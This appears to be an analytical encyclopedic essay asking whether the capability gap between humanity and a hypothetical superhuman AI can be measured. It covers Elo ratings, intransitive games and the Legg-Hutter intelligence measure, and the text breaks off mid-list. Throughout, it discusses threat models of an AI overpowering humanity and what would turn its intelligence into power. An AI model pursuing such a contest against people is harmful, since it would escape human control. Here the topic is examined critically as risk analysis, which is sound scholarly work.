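# Can the capability gap between humanity and a superhuman AI be defined and measured?

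## The claim that a superhuman AI would win, and what measuring its lead would involve

The capability gap between humanity and a superhuman AI is the amount by which the AI's ability to achieve its goals would exceed humanity's, if such an amount exists. The idea comes up in the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that exceeds humans across virtually all domains. Some writers take "humans" to mean any single person, while others take it to mean groups of experts working together, and the gap differs considerably between the two. Many people who fear that an ASI would destroy humanity argue that it would be so much more capable than humanity that it would be certain to win a conflict.

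The usual comparison is with chess, where a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo expresses one player's lead over another as a number that can be used to forecast results. It is harder to say whether anything similar exists for a contest between a machine and a species with governments, armies and laboratories.

### The Stockfish argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superhuman AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* answers that question with the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky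 and Soares argue that as AIs that steer the real world get smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, while their success in reaching their goals becomes easier to predict.

A footnote addresses how anyone can be surer of a chess game's result than of its moves, when everyone knows the rules and the result follows from the moves. According to the footnote, the rules settle an enormous number of facts about which positions lead where, and no player, Stockfish included, can see them all, but a stronger player sees more of them. When Stockfish makes a move that looks strange, its opponent should therefore conclude that he has missed something in the position and lower his estimate of his own chances.

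That seems right. The forecast rests on the belief that Stockfish is much stronger, which comes from a long record of games and not from the position on the board. An AI that steers the real world has no such record against humanity, so the argument needs "smarter" to predict who would win in the real world the way "stronger at chess" predicts who would win a game.

### Lee's objection

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disputes this step. He expects enough progress over the next decade to take superhuman AI seriously, and he accepts the book's argument that developers will not be able to make such systems reliably follow instructions. But he doubts that superhuman intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone.

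He argues that chess is a poor model for the world. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. None of this holds in war, where generals learn much of what matters only after the fighting has begun.

Lee's deeper objection uses the book's own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and they compare the process to evolution. If evolution ran again from a similar start, they argue, it would not produce the peacock's tail, and no amount of intelligence would let anyone predict the specifics. Lee agrees, and finds this hard to reconcile with the book's guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to work out how to design new organisms from DNA. He suspects that living things, wars, elections and cultures are too complex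 for any intelligence to predict or control completely. Where prediction fails, somebody has to run an experiment, and experiments take time and materials however clever the experimenter is.

The objection is older than Lee's version of it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence (2016) on how fast uncertainty accumulates in any time-series forecast, until the future becomes "too misty" to compute. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use chaos theory to put the argument in mathematical terms. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at size *e* and grows at rate *r*, it reaches an intolerable size *E* after a time of ln(*E*/*e*)/*r*. Measuring ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only a fixed amount, ln(10)/*r*, and a hundred times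 more precisely by only twice that. Their example is the weather, where the best simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

Readers who commented on the essay made the good point that people can get the outcome they want without predicting exactly what will happen. People cope with weather mostly by building things that withstand whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball out of the regions where it becomes unpredictable. One commenter also objected that the essay conflated the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient with the claim that it could not be far more capable than humans. An AI equivalent to trillions of clever people working together at a hundred times human speed would be far ahead of us even though it would be far from omniscient.

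This reply weakens Lee's complexity argument but does not refute it. A limit on prediction applies equally to humans and AI, so it narrows the gap only in activities where people already perform close to that limit. Nobody has shown whether war or politics is such an activity.

### Capability and power

Lee's remark about equal forces raises the difference between capability and power. Capability is what an agent can do on given tasks with given resources. Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes, and it depends on resources, tools and position as well as capability. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War with work that Roosevelt and Churchill could not have done, but, as Lee points out, the politicians stayed in charge. Only governments could enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages. He adds that a rogue AI would likewise begin with far fewer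 resources than the governments and companies it opposed.

This distinction is hard to see in chess because both players start with the same pieces, so the result reflects capability alone. If Stockfish started without its queen, that would no longer be true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede as much in an aside in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the book's website, where they say that no human cleverness stops Stockfish from reaching checkmate, "short of turning Stockfish off". A person who can switch the engine off has power over it without any skill at chess. Capability can earn power over time, and a poor start does not settle the outcome. But an argument that a more intelligent AI would win has to explain how its intelligence would become power, especially if humans owe most of their own power to tools.

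Lee's last objection is that humans would have help from AI too. Someone playing against a chess engine can get roughly even chances by following the advice of another copy of the engine. He expects rival laboratories to match the first superhuman AI within months, so the relevant gap is between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI". That gap may be small even if the one between the best AI and unaided humans is enormous.

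### Defined, measurable, knowable in advance

The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether there is any quantity in which the AI would be ahead, whether some procedure could estimate its lead, and whether anyone could make that estimate before a conflict.

A gap in ability can be undefined. Whether a champion swimmer is a better athlete than a champion weightlifter, for example, has no answer until someone says how much each event counts. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it, and they acknowledge that the two differ. Prediction has an objective score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the sky turns out blue, a forecaster who gave blue a probability of 80% loses 0.32 points (using base-2 logarithms) and one who gave it 50% loses 1 point, so the first leads by 0.68 points.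 Among scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, only the logarithm gives the same total whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two.

A gap in prediction is well defined once there is a list of questions, but its size depends on which questions are on the list. If they are all about the weather a month ahead, no forecaster will have a large lead.

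Steering has no such neutral score, because how well someone steers depends on their goal. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Alice, who hates pineapple on pizza, and Bob, who loves it. If dinner is pineapple pizza, Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well. In chess, the rules set both players' goals. Humanity has several billion people who want different things, so a measure of how well it steers would first need some account of what it is trying to achieve.

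A quantity can also be well defined but impossible to measure. The number of birds in flight over Europe at this moment is an exact whole number that nobody can count. Chess strength went unmeasured for a long time, and Elo's solution, set out in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), was indirect. He called a player's performance in a single game an abstraction that no one can measure objectively. He instead estimated strength from many results against opponents of known strength, and he wanted at least thirty games before he would trust a rating. Chess players can easily meet that requirement, but a war between humanity and a machine could not be repeated thirty times.

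Knowing the size of the lead before a conflict is harder still. A rope has a definite breaking load, which an engineer can measure exactly by loading the rope until it snaps. Before that, she can only estimate it from tests on other ropes of the same make. If a conflict with an AI is also a test to destruction, any earlier estimate has to come from other contests, and someone must argue that those contests resemble the real one closely enough.

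The weaker side's impressions may not help much either. During the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and a top professional, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that the machine's games looked even to human players until the machine won. If that pattern were general, the losing side would misjudge the gap up to the end. But AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, so Yudkowsky had misjudged the gap too, even though Go has a fixed board and the moves were public. He added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his essay and that it might take years to learn what truly superhuman Go looks like.

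### What kind of number

If there is a quantity, it matters what sort of number expresses it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types in the 1940s, and three of them matter here. (The fourth, the nominal scale, only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts.)

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because "first" and "second" don't show whether one second or one minute separated the runners. Mineral hardness can be ranked the same way, by which stone scratches which, and the ranking need not show how much harder one stone is than another. An interval scale adds distances. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Celsius has no true zero, though, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, those two temperatures are 283 and 293, a difference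 of about 3.5%. Kelvin, weight and length are ratio scales, where "twice as much" makes sense.

Statisticians have disputed this scheme, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide the design of statistical software. It works well enough, though, for working out what kind of scale a claim requires. "The AI is smarter than humanity" requires only an order. "The AI is far smarter" requires distances, because an order alone can't distinguish a small lead from a large one. "The AI is a thousand times smarter" also requires a zero point of intelligence, and it is hard to think what that would be.

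We can confidently forecast that Stockfish will win because we know that its lead is large. If we knew only that it ranked above its opponent, we could expect it to score more than half the points, but that could mean 51%.

### The Elo formula

People who make this argument have Elo's rating system in mind because it provides a number for the lead and a rule for forecasting results from that number without predicting individual moves. Elo deliberately used an interval scale, remarking that an ordering might be enough to rank players but could not show how much better one is than another. He also called his system universal, suitable for any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs, but this is true only if one number per competitor is enough to predict who beats whom.

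In the form most people now use, the expected score of player A against player B is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With *d* = 0 the power of ten is 1, and the expected score is ½. With *d* = 200 the power is 10^(−0.5), about 0.316, and A expects 1/1.316, or 0.76. With *d* = 400 it is 0.1, and A expects 1/1.1, or 0.91.

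The odds, A's expected score divided by B's, equal 10^(d/400), so every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten, whatever the players' ratings. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it doesn't give the chance of winning. A score of 0.76 over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. The difference hardly matters in a tournament, but it would matter in a conflict where one defeat is final and a draw means that both sides survive.

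Published figures and actual results differ slightly from the curve. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, give an expected score of 0.92 for a lead of 400 points, because FIDE uses a table that the formula only approximates. In actual play, favourites do slightly worse than the formula predicts. They scored 88.2% in the 836 games with a difference of exactly 400 points that a ChessBase article, *The Elo rating system*, counted. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between people and also found that underdogs do better than it predicts. Among computer engines, he found that the stronger engine does better than predicted. These errors are a few percentage points, and the formula is very good for most purposes.

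The formula also contradicts Lee's claim that, because chess players start with equal resources, even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 0.57, which is a real advantage over a long match but a poor basis for betting on one game. Stockfish is a safe bet because its lead is so large. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, puts the best engines about 800 points above the best humans, and by the formula the human would then score about one point in a hundred games. That lead is an average, and Stockfish can still misjudge particular positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position, with extra White pieces that can do nothing, which people see at once is a draw but Stockfish rates as winning for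 White.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, and FIDE itself calls the scale arbitrary. A player rated 2800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1400, and a player has a rating only in relation to the players he is compared with. Similarly, the gap between humanity and an ASI could have a size even if neither side had a meaningful score of its own.

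If one side wins every game, the formula cannot be used to calculate its lead, because no finite lead gives an expected score of exactly 1. Elo notes that a perfect score leaves the rating indeterminate, and FIDE's table lists a notional 800 points for that case. Someone who has lost twenty games out of twenty to Stockfish knows that the gap is large but cannot tell from those games alone whether it is 800 points or 2,000.

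## When a single rating can predict who wins

In Elo's formula, every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten, so the base-10 logarithm of A's odds against B (the log-odds) is A's rating minus B's, divided by 400. Rating differences can therefore forecast results only if the log-odds of every pairing is a difference between two numbers, one for each player.

### The additivity test

Differences of this kind have to add up. Writing each player's letter for his rating,

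(A − B) + (B − C) = A − C

so the log-odds of A against C must equal the log-odds of A against B plus those of B against C. A contest with this property is additive. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so anyone can run the test without calculating a rating: multiply the odds of A against B, of B against C and of C against A, and see whether the answer is 1.

Conversely, if every trio of players passes the test, accurate ratings exist. We can construct them by giving any one player a rating of zero and rating everyone else at 400 times their log-odds against him. The difference between any two ratings then gives the right odds for that pair, because the pair and the reference player form a trio that passed. So accurate ratings exist exactly when the contest is additive. Additivity is a demanding condition, because ten players have 45 pairings but their ratings provide only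 nine adjustable numbers, since only differences matter.

If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, ratings of 800, 400 and 0 fit both results and predict odds of 100 to 1 for A against C. But if A and C play a long match and the odds turn out to be 15 to 1, that corresponds to a lead of 470 points, not 800. The results are still transitive, since A beats both B and C and B beats C, but they are not additive, so no three ratings fit them all.

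Results like these aren't strange. If the weaker player won one game in sixteen through accidents unrelated to skill, no lead in skill could raise the stronger player's odds above 15 to 1.

A rating system would still produce ratings from these results, but if the three pairs meet equally often, all three of its forecasts would be wrong. The best fit puts neighbouring players about 329 points apart, which makes A a 6.6 to 1 favourite over B and a 44 to 1 favourite over C.

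In some contests, the players can't be ranked from best to worst. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one nearly always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, so that each beats one of the others at odds of 10 to 1. If a single rating could predict the results, the odds around the circle would multiply to 1, but they multiply to 1,000. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they predict an even match in every pairing. It makes no sense to ask how much better one of these players is than another.

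### Two numbers per player

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo ratings can fail more seriously, by putting players in the wrong order even in a transitive game. Suppose player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 55% of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. Player 1 is the best, being the favourite against both opponents. But when all pairs meet equally often, the order of the ratings follows total scores. If each pair plays once, player 1 averages 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points and player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Player 2 therefore gets the higher rating, and the Elo formula wrongly makes player 2 the favourite against player 1.

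Their remedy starts from the disc game, a model that earlier work by David Balduzzi and others introduced. Each player has two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the log-odds of player *i* against player *j* are

*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ

The two numbers place each player at a point on a plane. Player *i* beats everyone who lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from *i* around the origin. If the players surround the origin, some of their wins form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If they all lie on one side of it, there are no cycles and the players have a definite order. Bertrand and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities, apart from the borderline case where the origin lies exactly on the edge of the group. They also prove that any table of results is a sum of disc games, at most one of which has a definite order.

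When there is an order, the two numbers have a natural reading. The formula becomes

log-odds = *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

where *s* = *u*/*v* is the player's strength and *v* is his consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite. A player with high consistency beats weaker opponents more reliably and also loses to stronger ones more reliably. Elo's system is the special case in which everybody has the same consistency.

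This handles the example with odds of 15 to 1. With base-10 logarithms, if A, B and C have strengths of 1.18, 0.59 and 0 and consistencies of 1, 1.7 and 1, the formula gives odds of 10 to 1, 10 to 1 and 15 to 1. That proves very little, because six numbers can be chosen to fit any three results. A fair test has to use results that played no part in choosing the numbers.

For that test, Bertrand and colleagues took tables of results, hid a fifth of the entries, fitted each model to the rest and compared its forecasts with the hidden entries. On an artificial game with nothing but cycles, Elo's mean squared error was 0.079, so its probabilities were typically off by about 0.28, while the disc model's error was almost zero. On a game that was three-quarters Elo and one-quarter cycles, using two numbers per player barely reduced the error (0.0098 against 0.010), and it took four to bring it below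 0.001. On tables from real games between computer programs, the disc model did better than Elo on average, and it gained most in games with many cycles, such as Kuhn poker, a miniature version of poker. In Connect Four, extra numbers did not improve the forecasts, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

They also fitted the model to human games, 4.7 million of chess from the website Lichess and 1.7 million of the strategy video game StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every player's consistency was positive, which means the model found a definite order. StarCraft looked less orderly than chess even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games. So "transitive, not additive", the phrase in their title, seems a fair description of strong chess players. But the chess data covered only players rated at least 2200 facing players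 rated at least 2400, and people who meet 80 times are usually well matched, so data of this kind can't show what happens when one side is enormously better.

### Where the cycles are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, are more helpful on that point. They suggest that the games people like to play have two features. Practice makes players better, so there is a real scale of skill, and at any given level there are several styles that beat one another. As players improve, the second feature fades. If height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies caught up in cycles, the game has the shape of a spinning top, widest somewhere below the middle and narrow at both ends. (The lower point exists because it takes some skill to lose to everybody.)

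They tested this on nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II. For most of them they generated about a thousand computer players of varying strength, mainly by changing how far each one searched ahead, and worked out the result of every pairing. They then sorted the players into clusters. The top cluster contains the strategies a player would have to mix at random so that no opponent could beat him on average. They removed that cluster and repeated the calculation on the remaining players until none were left. A large cluster means many strategies at that level counter one another. In all nine games the clusters were largest at middle levels of strength and shrank towards the top.

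They also proved that long cycles must exist. Go, for instance, has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. The proof constructs players who use their opening moves to identify themselves, look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Nobody trying to win would play like that, so such cycles don't affect play between good players.

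Data from human play shows a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used over a billion online games and found that cycles were most common among players rated 1300 to 1700 and became rarer above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess based on more than 10,000 game records, found cycles concentrated among strategies that win between 40% and 60% of the time. The evidence in the chess study is weaker than its size suggests, because it treated all players in a narrow band of ratings as one player, which averages away individual styles. Where two bands had never met, it filled in the result predicted by Elo's formula, which can't produce a cycle.

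This work gives some support to the expectation that a far more capable side will win. If cycles occur mainly among strategies of similar strength, they should not change who is favoured when one player is far ahead, and we could predict the winner confidently even if our estimate of the lead were badly wrong. In the example above, A is the favourite against C whether the odds are 15 to 1 or 100 to 1.

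I see two limits to this, both from the paper itself. The first is that the paper aims to describe games that humans find interesting. People keep playing a game if practice makes them better at it and drop it if it doesn't, so the surviving games have a strong scale of skill. Wars have not been selected in this way. The exceptions the paper reports are games that theorists invented for study, including Blotto, the most warlike game on its list. In Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. The clusters in Blotto keep growing as skill rises, because a good commander has to choose unpredictably among more and more deployments.

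The other limit is that the ordering of clusters holds only on average, so a particular strategy in a lower cluster can still beat one in a higher cluster. A machine that is generally much better than its opponents can therefore lose to someone who has found its weak spot. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits against OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2.

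### Ratings that depend on who plays whom

When the true log-odds of a contest aren't additive, the ratings also depend on how often each pair of players meets. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves this for the standard method, which moves a few points from loser to winner after each game. The proof concerns the ratings at which no player expects to gain or lose points. Exactly one such set of ratings exists, as long as a chain of games connects every player to every other.

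The ratings of the three players from earlier depend on who plays whom. If A plays B and B plays C, but A and C never meet, A ends up rated 800 points above C. If A plays both of the others but they never play each other, A's lead over C is 470 points. B's lead over C is then only 70, which implies odds of 1.5 to 1 when the true odds are 10 to 1. The players' abilities are the same in both cases. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that such scores lose their meaning. That is a little strong for a nearly additive contest, where the possible ratings would lie close together, but it is a fair warning when two players have been compared only through other opponents.

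If no chain of games links two groups of players, ratings can't be compared between the groups. Each group's ratings have their own arbitrary zero, and the games don't determine the distance between the two zeros.

### People and chess engines

Even in chess, human and engine ratings are not directly comparable. People earn their ratings against people, and engines earn theirs against engines, on lists such as the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). Sanjaya and colleagues note that an Elo rating is valid only within its own pool of players. They could convert between Lichess, US federation and FIDE ratings with a linear formula because many people hold more than one of these ratings. Top engines and top humans no longer play each other on equal terms often enough to link their ratings this way.

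The usual solution is to compare new engines with old engines that played humans years ago. A contributor to *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, says this is the best anyone can do. It means adding the log-odds between humans and the old engine to the log-odds between the old engine and the new one, which is valid only if log-odds in chess are additive over the whole distance.

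*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. The 818-point lead is close to the University at Buffalo's 800, so the human can again expect about one point from a hundred games.

There are reasons to doubt that figure. Larry Kaufman, in *elo ratings in stockfish*, says that engine ratings are known to overstate differences in human terms. A contributor to *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* uses a rule of thumb that the FIDE rating is 0.70 times the CCRL rating plus 840. If the 3700 is on the CCRL scale, it becomes 3430 and the lead shrinks to 548 points. The engine's expected score is then 0.959, so the human gets about four points from a hundred games instead of one. The same contributor warns that extrapolating beyond the range of the data is useless, and Stockfish is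 probably well outside that range.

The rule of thumb that an engine rated 2800 equals a person rated 2800 could instead underestimate the engine. A contributor to *CCRL scaling versus human player* considers even this rule conservative, meaning that the engine is probably stronger. He adds that people play above their rating until they run out of memorised opening moves, and that an engine's strength depends on its hardware.

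Chess engines would win a normal match so easily that people now measure themselves against ones that start with fewer pieces. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match 14–2 to a version of the engine Leela that played without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 to a version that played without a rook, although he had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did.

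These matches also show how much the gap depends on conditions such as thinking time. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives results for the rook-odds engine at two speeds. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it performed at a rating of 2909. In games with ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, against players rated 2166 on average, it performed at 2321. The two groups of opponents were very different, so the comparison is rough. If the ratings are taken at face value, the formula makes the engine a slight favourite over a player rated 2882 in the fast games but gives it an expected score of only about 0.04 against the same player in the slow ones.

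Stockfish would still beat a person in an ordinary game. Its rating lead is uncertain by hundreds of points, but every estimate is large, and decades of games between people and engines support this prediction.

### What a conflict with an AI lacks

No such record exists for a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI, because humanity as a whole has never fought anyone and so has no rating. One could try to connect the two through a chain of contests between people and weaker AIs, or between companies and governments, but each link would involve different players in a different kind of contest, and the forecast would depend on which links one chose.

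The contest would also happen only once, whereas Bertrand and colleagues needed more than 80 games between the same two people before the ranking in chess became clear. Repeated games are useful only if the players stay roughly the same, and an AI that improves itself, or a humanity that mobilises in response, would change from month to month.

A real conflict would also have no fixed rules. In the Leela games, the engine's performance moved by almost 600 points when the clock and the opponents changed, even though the rules of movement stayed the same. Nobody has agreed how long a real conflict lasts, what resources each side starts with or which moves are legal, and both sides would try to change these conditions in their own favour.

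Finally, Elo's formula needs a result that can be written as a number between 0 and 1. Hamilton and colleagues simplify further by leaving out draws. A conflict with an AI could end with humanity extinct, alive but powerless, or in control after losing a billion people, or with a settlement that gives the AI some of what it wanted. Someone has to decide which of these count as wins, and that decision can greatly change the probability of winning.

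### Probability without a rating

One can reply that a probability doesn't need a rating scale. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and people can reasonably hold degrees of belief about events that happen only once. A voter can think a candidate has a 70% chance of winning without having seen the same election repeatedly. So someone can believe that a superhuman AI would have a 99% chance of beating humanity, and act on that belief, without claiming that the two sides have Elo ratings.

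It is possible to estimate the probability that an AI would win without giving it a rating. Refusing to estimate wouldn't help, since governments have to decide what to do about AI, and their decisions will imply some view of the risk. But an estimate made without a rating lacks the evidence a rating would provide. In chess, a player's rating lead is evidence that they will win because it comes from other games. If "far more capable" only means "I expect it to win", it can't also be a reason to expect that. Any probability can be converted into a rating lead (99% is 798 points), but this only expresses the same belief in different units.

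Bayesian reasoning also puts few limits on the number. It requires each person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but two people can both meet that requirement when one says 99% and the other says 30%. Two chess fans who disagree that much can settle it by watching a match. Here, people who disagree would have to argue about which other cases are similar enough to count as evidence, which is the same problem as choosing the links in a chain.

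*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that an AI could have blind spots, as Stockfish does, and still win a fight for control of the future. This is some reason to think an AI victory more likely, because it answers the objection that an AI must be better at everything to win. The strength of the argument depends on whether the weaker side can steer the contest towards the blind spots. That is hard in chess, because the stronger player also influences which positions arise, but the exploits against OpenAI Five suggest that it is sometimes possible elsewhere.

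Any estimate of the AI's chance of winning also has to allow for doubt about whether a conflict would work like chess. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it would, with the AI 800 points ahead, and gives the AI a 50% chance otherwise. The probability that the AI wins is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89. Doubling the lead to 1,600 points raises it only to 0.90. Becoming 95% sure that the conflict would work like chess, with the lead still at 800, raises it to about 0.97. Once the supposed gap is large, evidence of a larger one hardly changes the forecast, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether a gap in ability would decide the contest.

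## Whether general intelligence can be put on one scale

Measuring whether an AI is ahead of humanity in general requires a scale that covers many kinds of task, whereas a chess rating covers only one game. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the most ambitious attempt to define such a scale, and Google DeepMind has since based its definition of ASI on their measure.

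Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a later paper by Legg and Joel Veness. Legg and Hutter concluded that the common core of these definitions was an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed that idea as a formula.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

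In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if he is right. A good player starts by guessing one, which is right half the time if the coins are fair, and changes his guess if the results suggest they aren't. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this format.

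An agent's score is

score of agent π = the sum, over every computable environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. An environment is "computable" if a program could simulate it, including any randomness. Legg and Hutter argue that this requirement excludes very little, since standard physics contains no law that a computer could not simulate.

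K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple despite its length, because a short loop can print it. No short program can print a typical random string of that length. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts for about a millionth as much.

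There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all be given equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones so that the measure rewards the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 next, but we'd mark 58 wrong.

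Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that the score puts all agents on a single scale and, unlike an Elo rating, does not depend on which other agents exist. The size of the gap between two agents' scores would also have a meaning. It would be the extra reward that the better agent could expect to earn in an environment drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.

The measure favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

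Nobody can calculate these scores for real agents. Calculating them requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment, and no general procedure can determine which of the shorter candidates would ever finish running. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation. Legg and Veness accept that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, so they work on approximations. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, and wondered whether people might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

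The emphasis on simple environments also makes the score a poor guide to how an agent would do in a conflict. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a recurring criticism that this weighting is used in place of an actual measure of difficulty and gives the simplest problems a very high weight. A description of a war or an economy is far more than 20 bits longer than a description of a coin game, so an agent's score depends almost entirely on tasks that have little to do with conflict.

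### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure K on a chosen idealised computer, the reference machine. It must be universal, meaning that it can run any program written for any other computer. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one machine to the other. That hardly matters if K is a million, but it matters more for the score because the weights are powers of two, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100.

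Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that using a different machine could change which of two agents scored higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be if nobody restricts the choice of machine. They used a slightly different version of the measure, but the same idea applies.

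Suppose that agent A scores 0.8 and agent B scores 0.3, and that A's first action is always "left" and B's is always "right". Suppose also that one environment gives the full reward forever to an agent that starts with "right" and never gives any to one that starts with "left". Someone can design a universal machine on which nearly all short programs describe this environment, so that it gets 99% of the weight and all other environments share the remaining 1% in their old proportions. Switching to this machine, with no change to either agent, lowers A's score to 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and raises B's to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993.

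Changing the reference machine can also give the best possible agent a low score. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. It has the top score by definition, although no computer could run it. Leike and Hutter prove that for any such agent there is another reference machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. In their construction, the environment behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy and gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. If the chosen policy is to do nothing, then doing nothing is very nearly the best policy.

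These machines seem rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to require short translators between the candidate machine and an ordinary one, but some rigged machines meet this requirement. One such machine holds AIXI to an arbitrary policy as long as AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. The translator that runs ordinary programs on it is only 7 bits long, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural weighting from how easily machines simulate one another, but found that no such weighting exists. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest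 internal states. This would settle the choice, but it is hard to see why the machine with the fewest states should determine how much more intelligent one agent is than another.

The Legg-Hutter measure defines infinitely many scales, one for each reference machine. On each scale, the gap between two agents is an exact number. Scales based on sensible reference machines may well rank agents in the same order when the agents are very far apart. Legg and Hutter expected this but did not prove it.

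### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a broader claim. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as an AI with roughly human breadth, is undefined until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance and what resources the agent may use. Given all that, an agent counts as AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. Five form the core:

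- breadth, meaning that it succeeds on nearly all tasks drawn from the mix
- adaptivity, meaning that it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice
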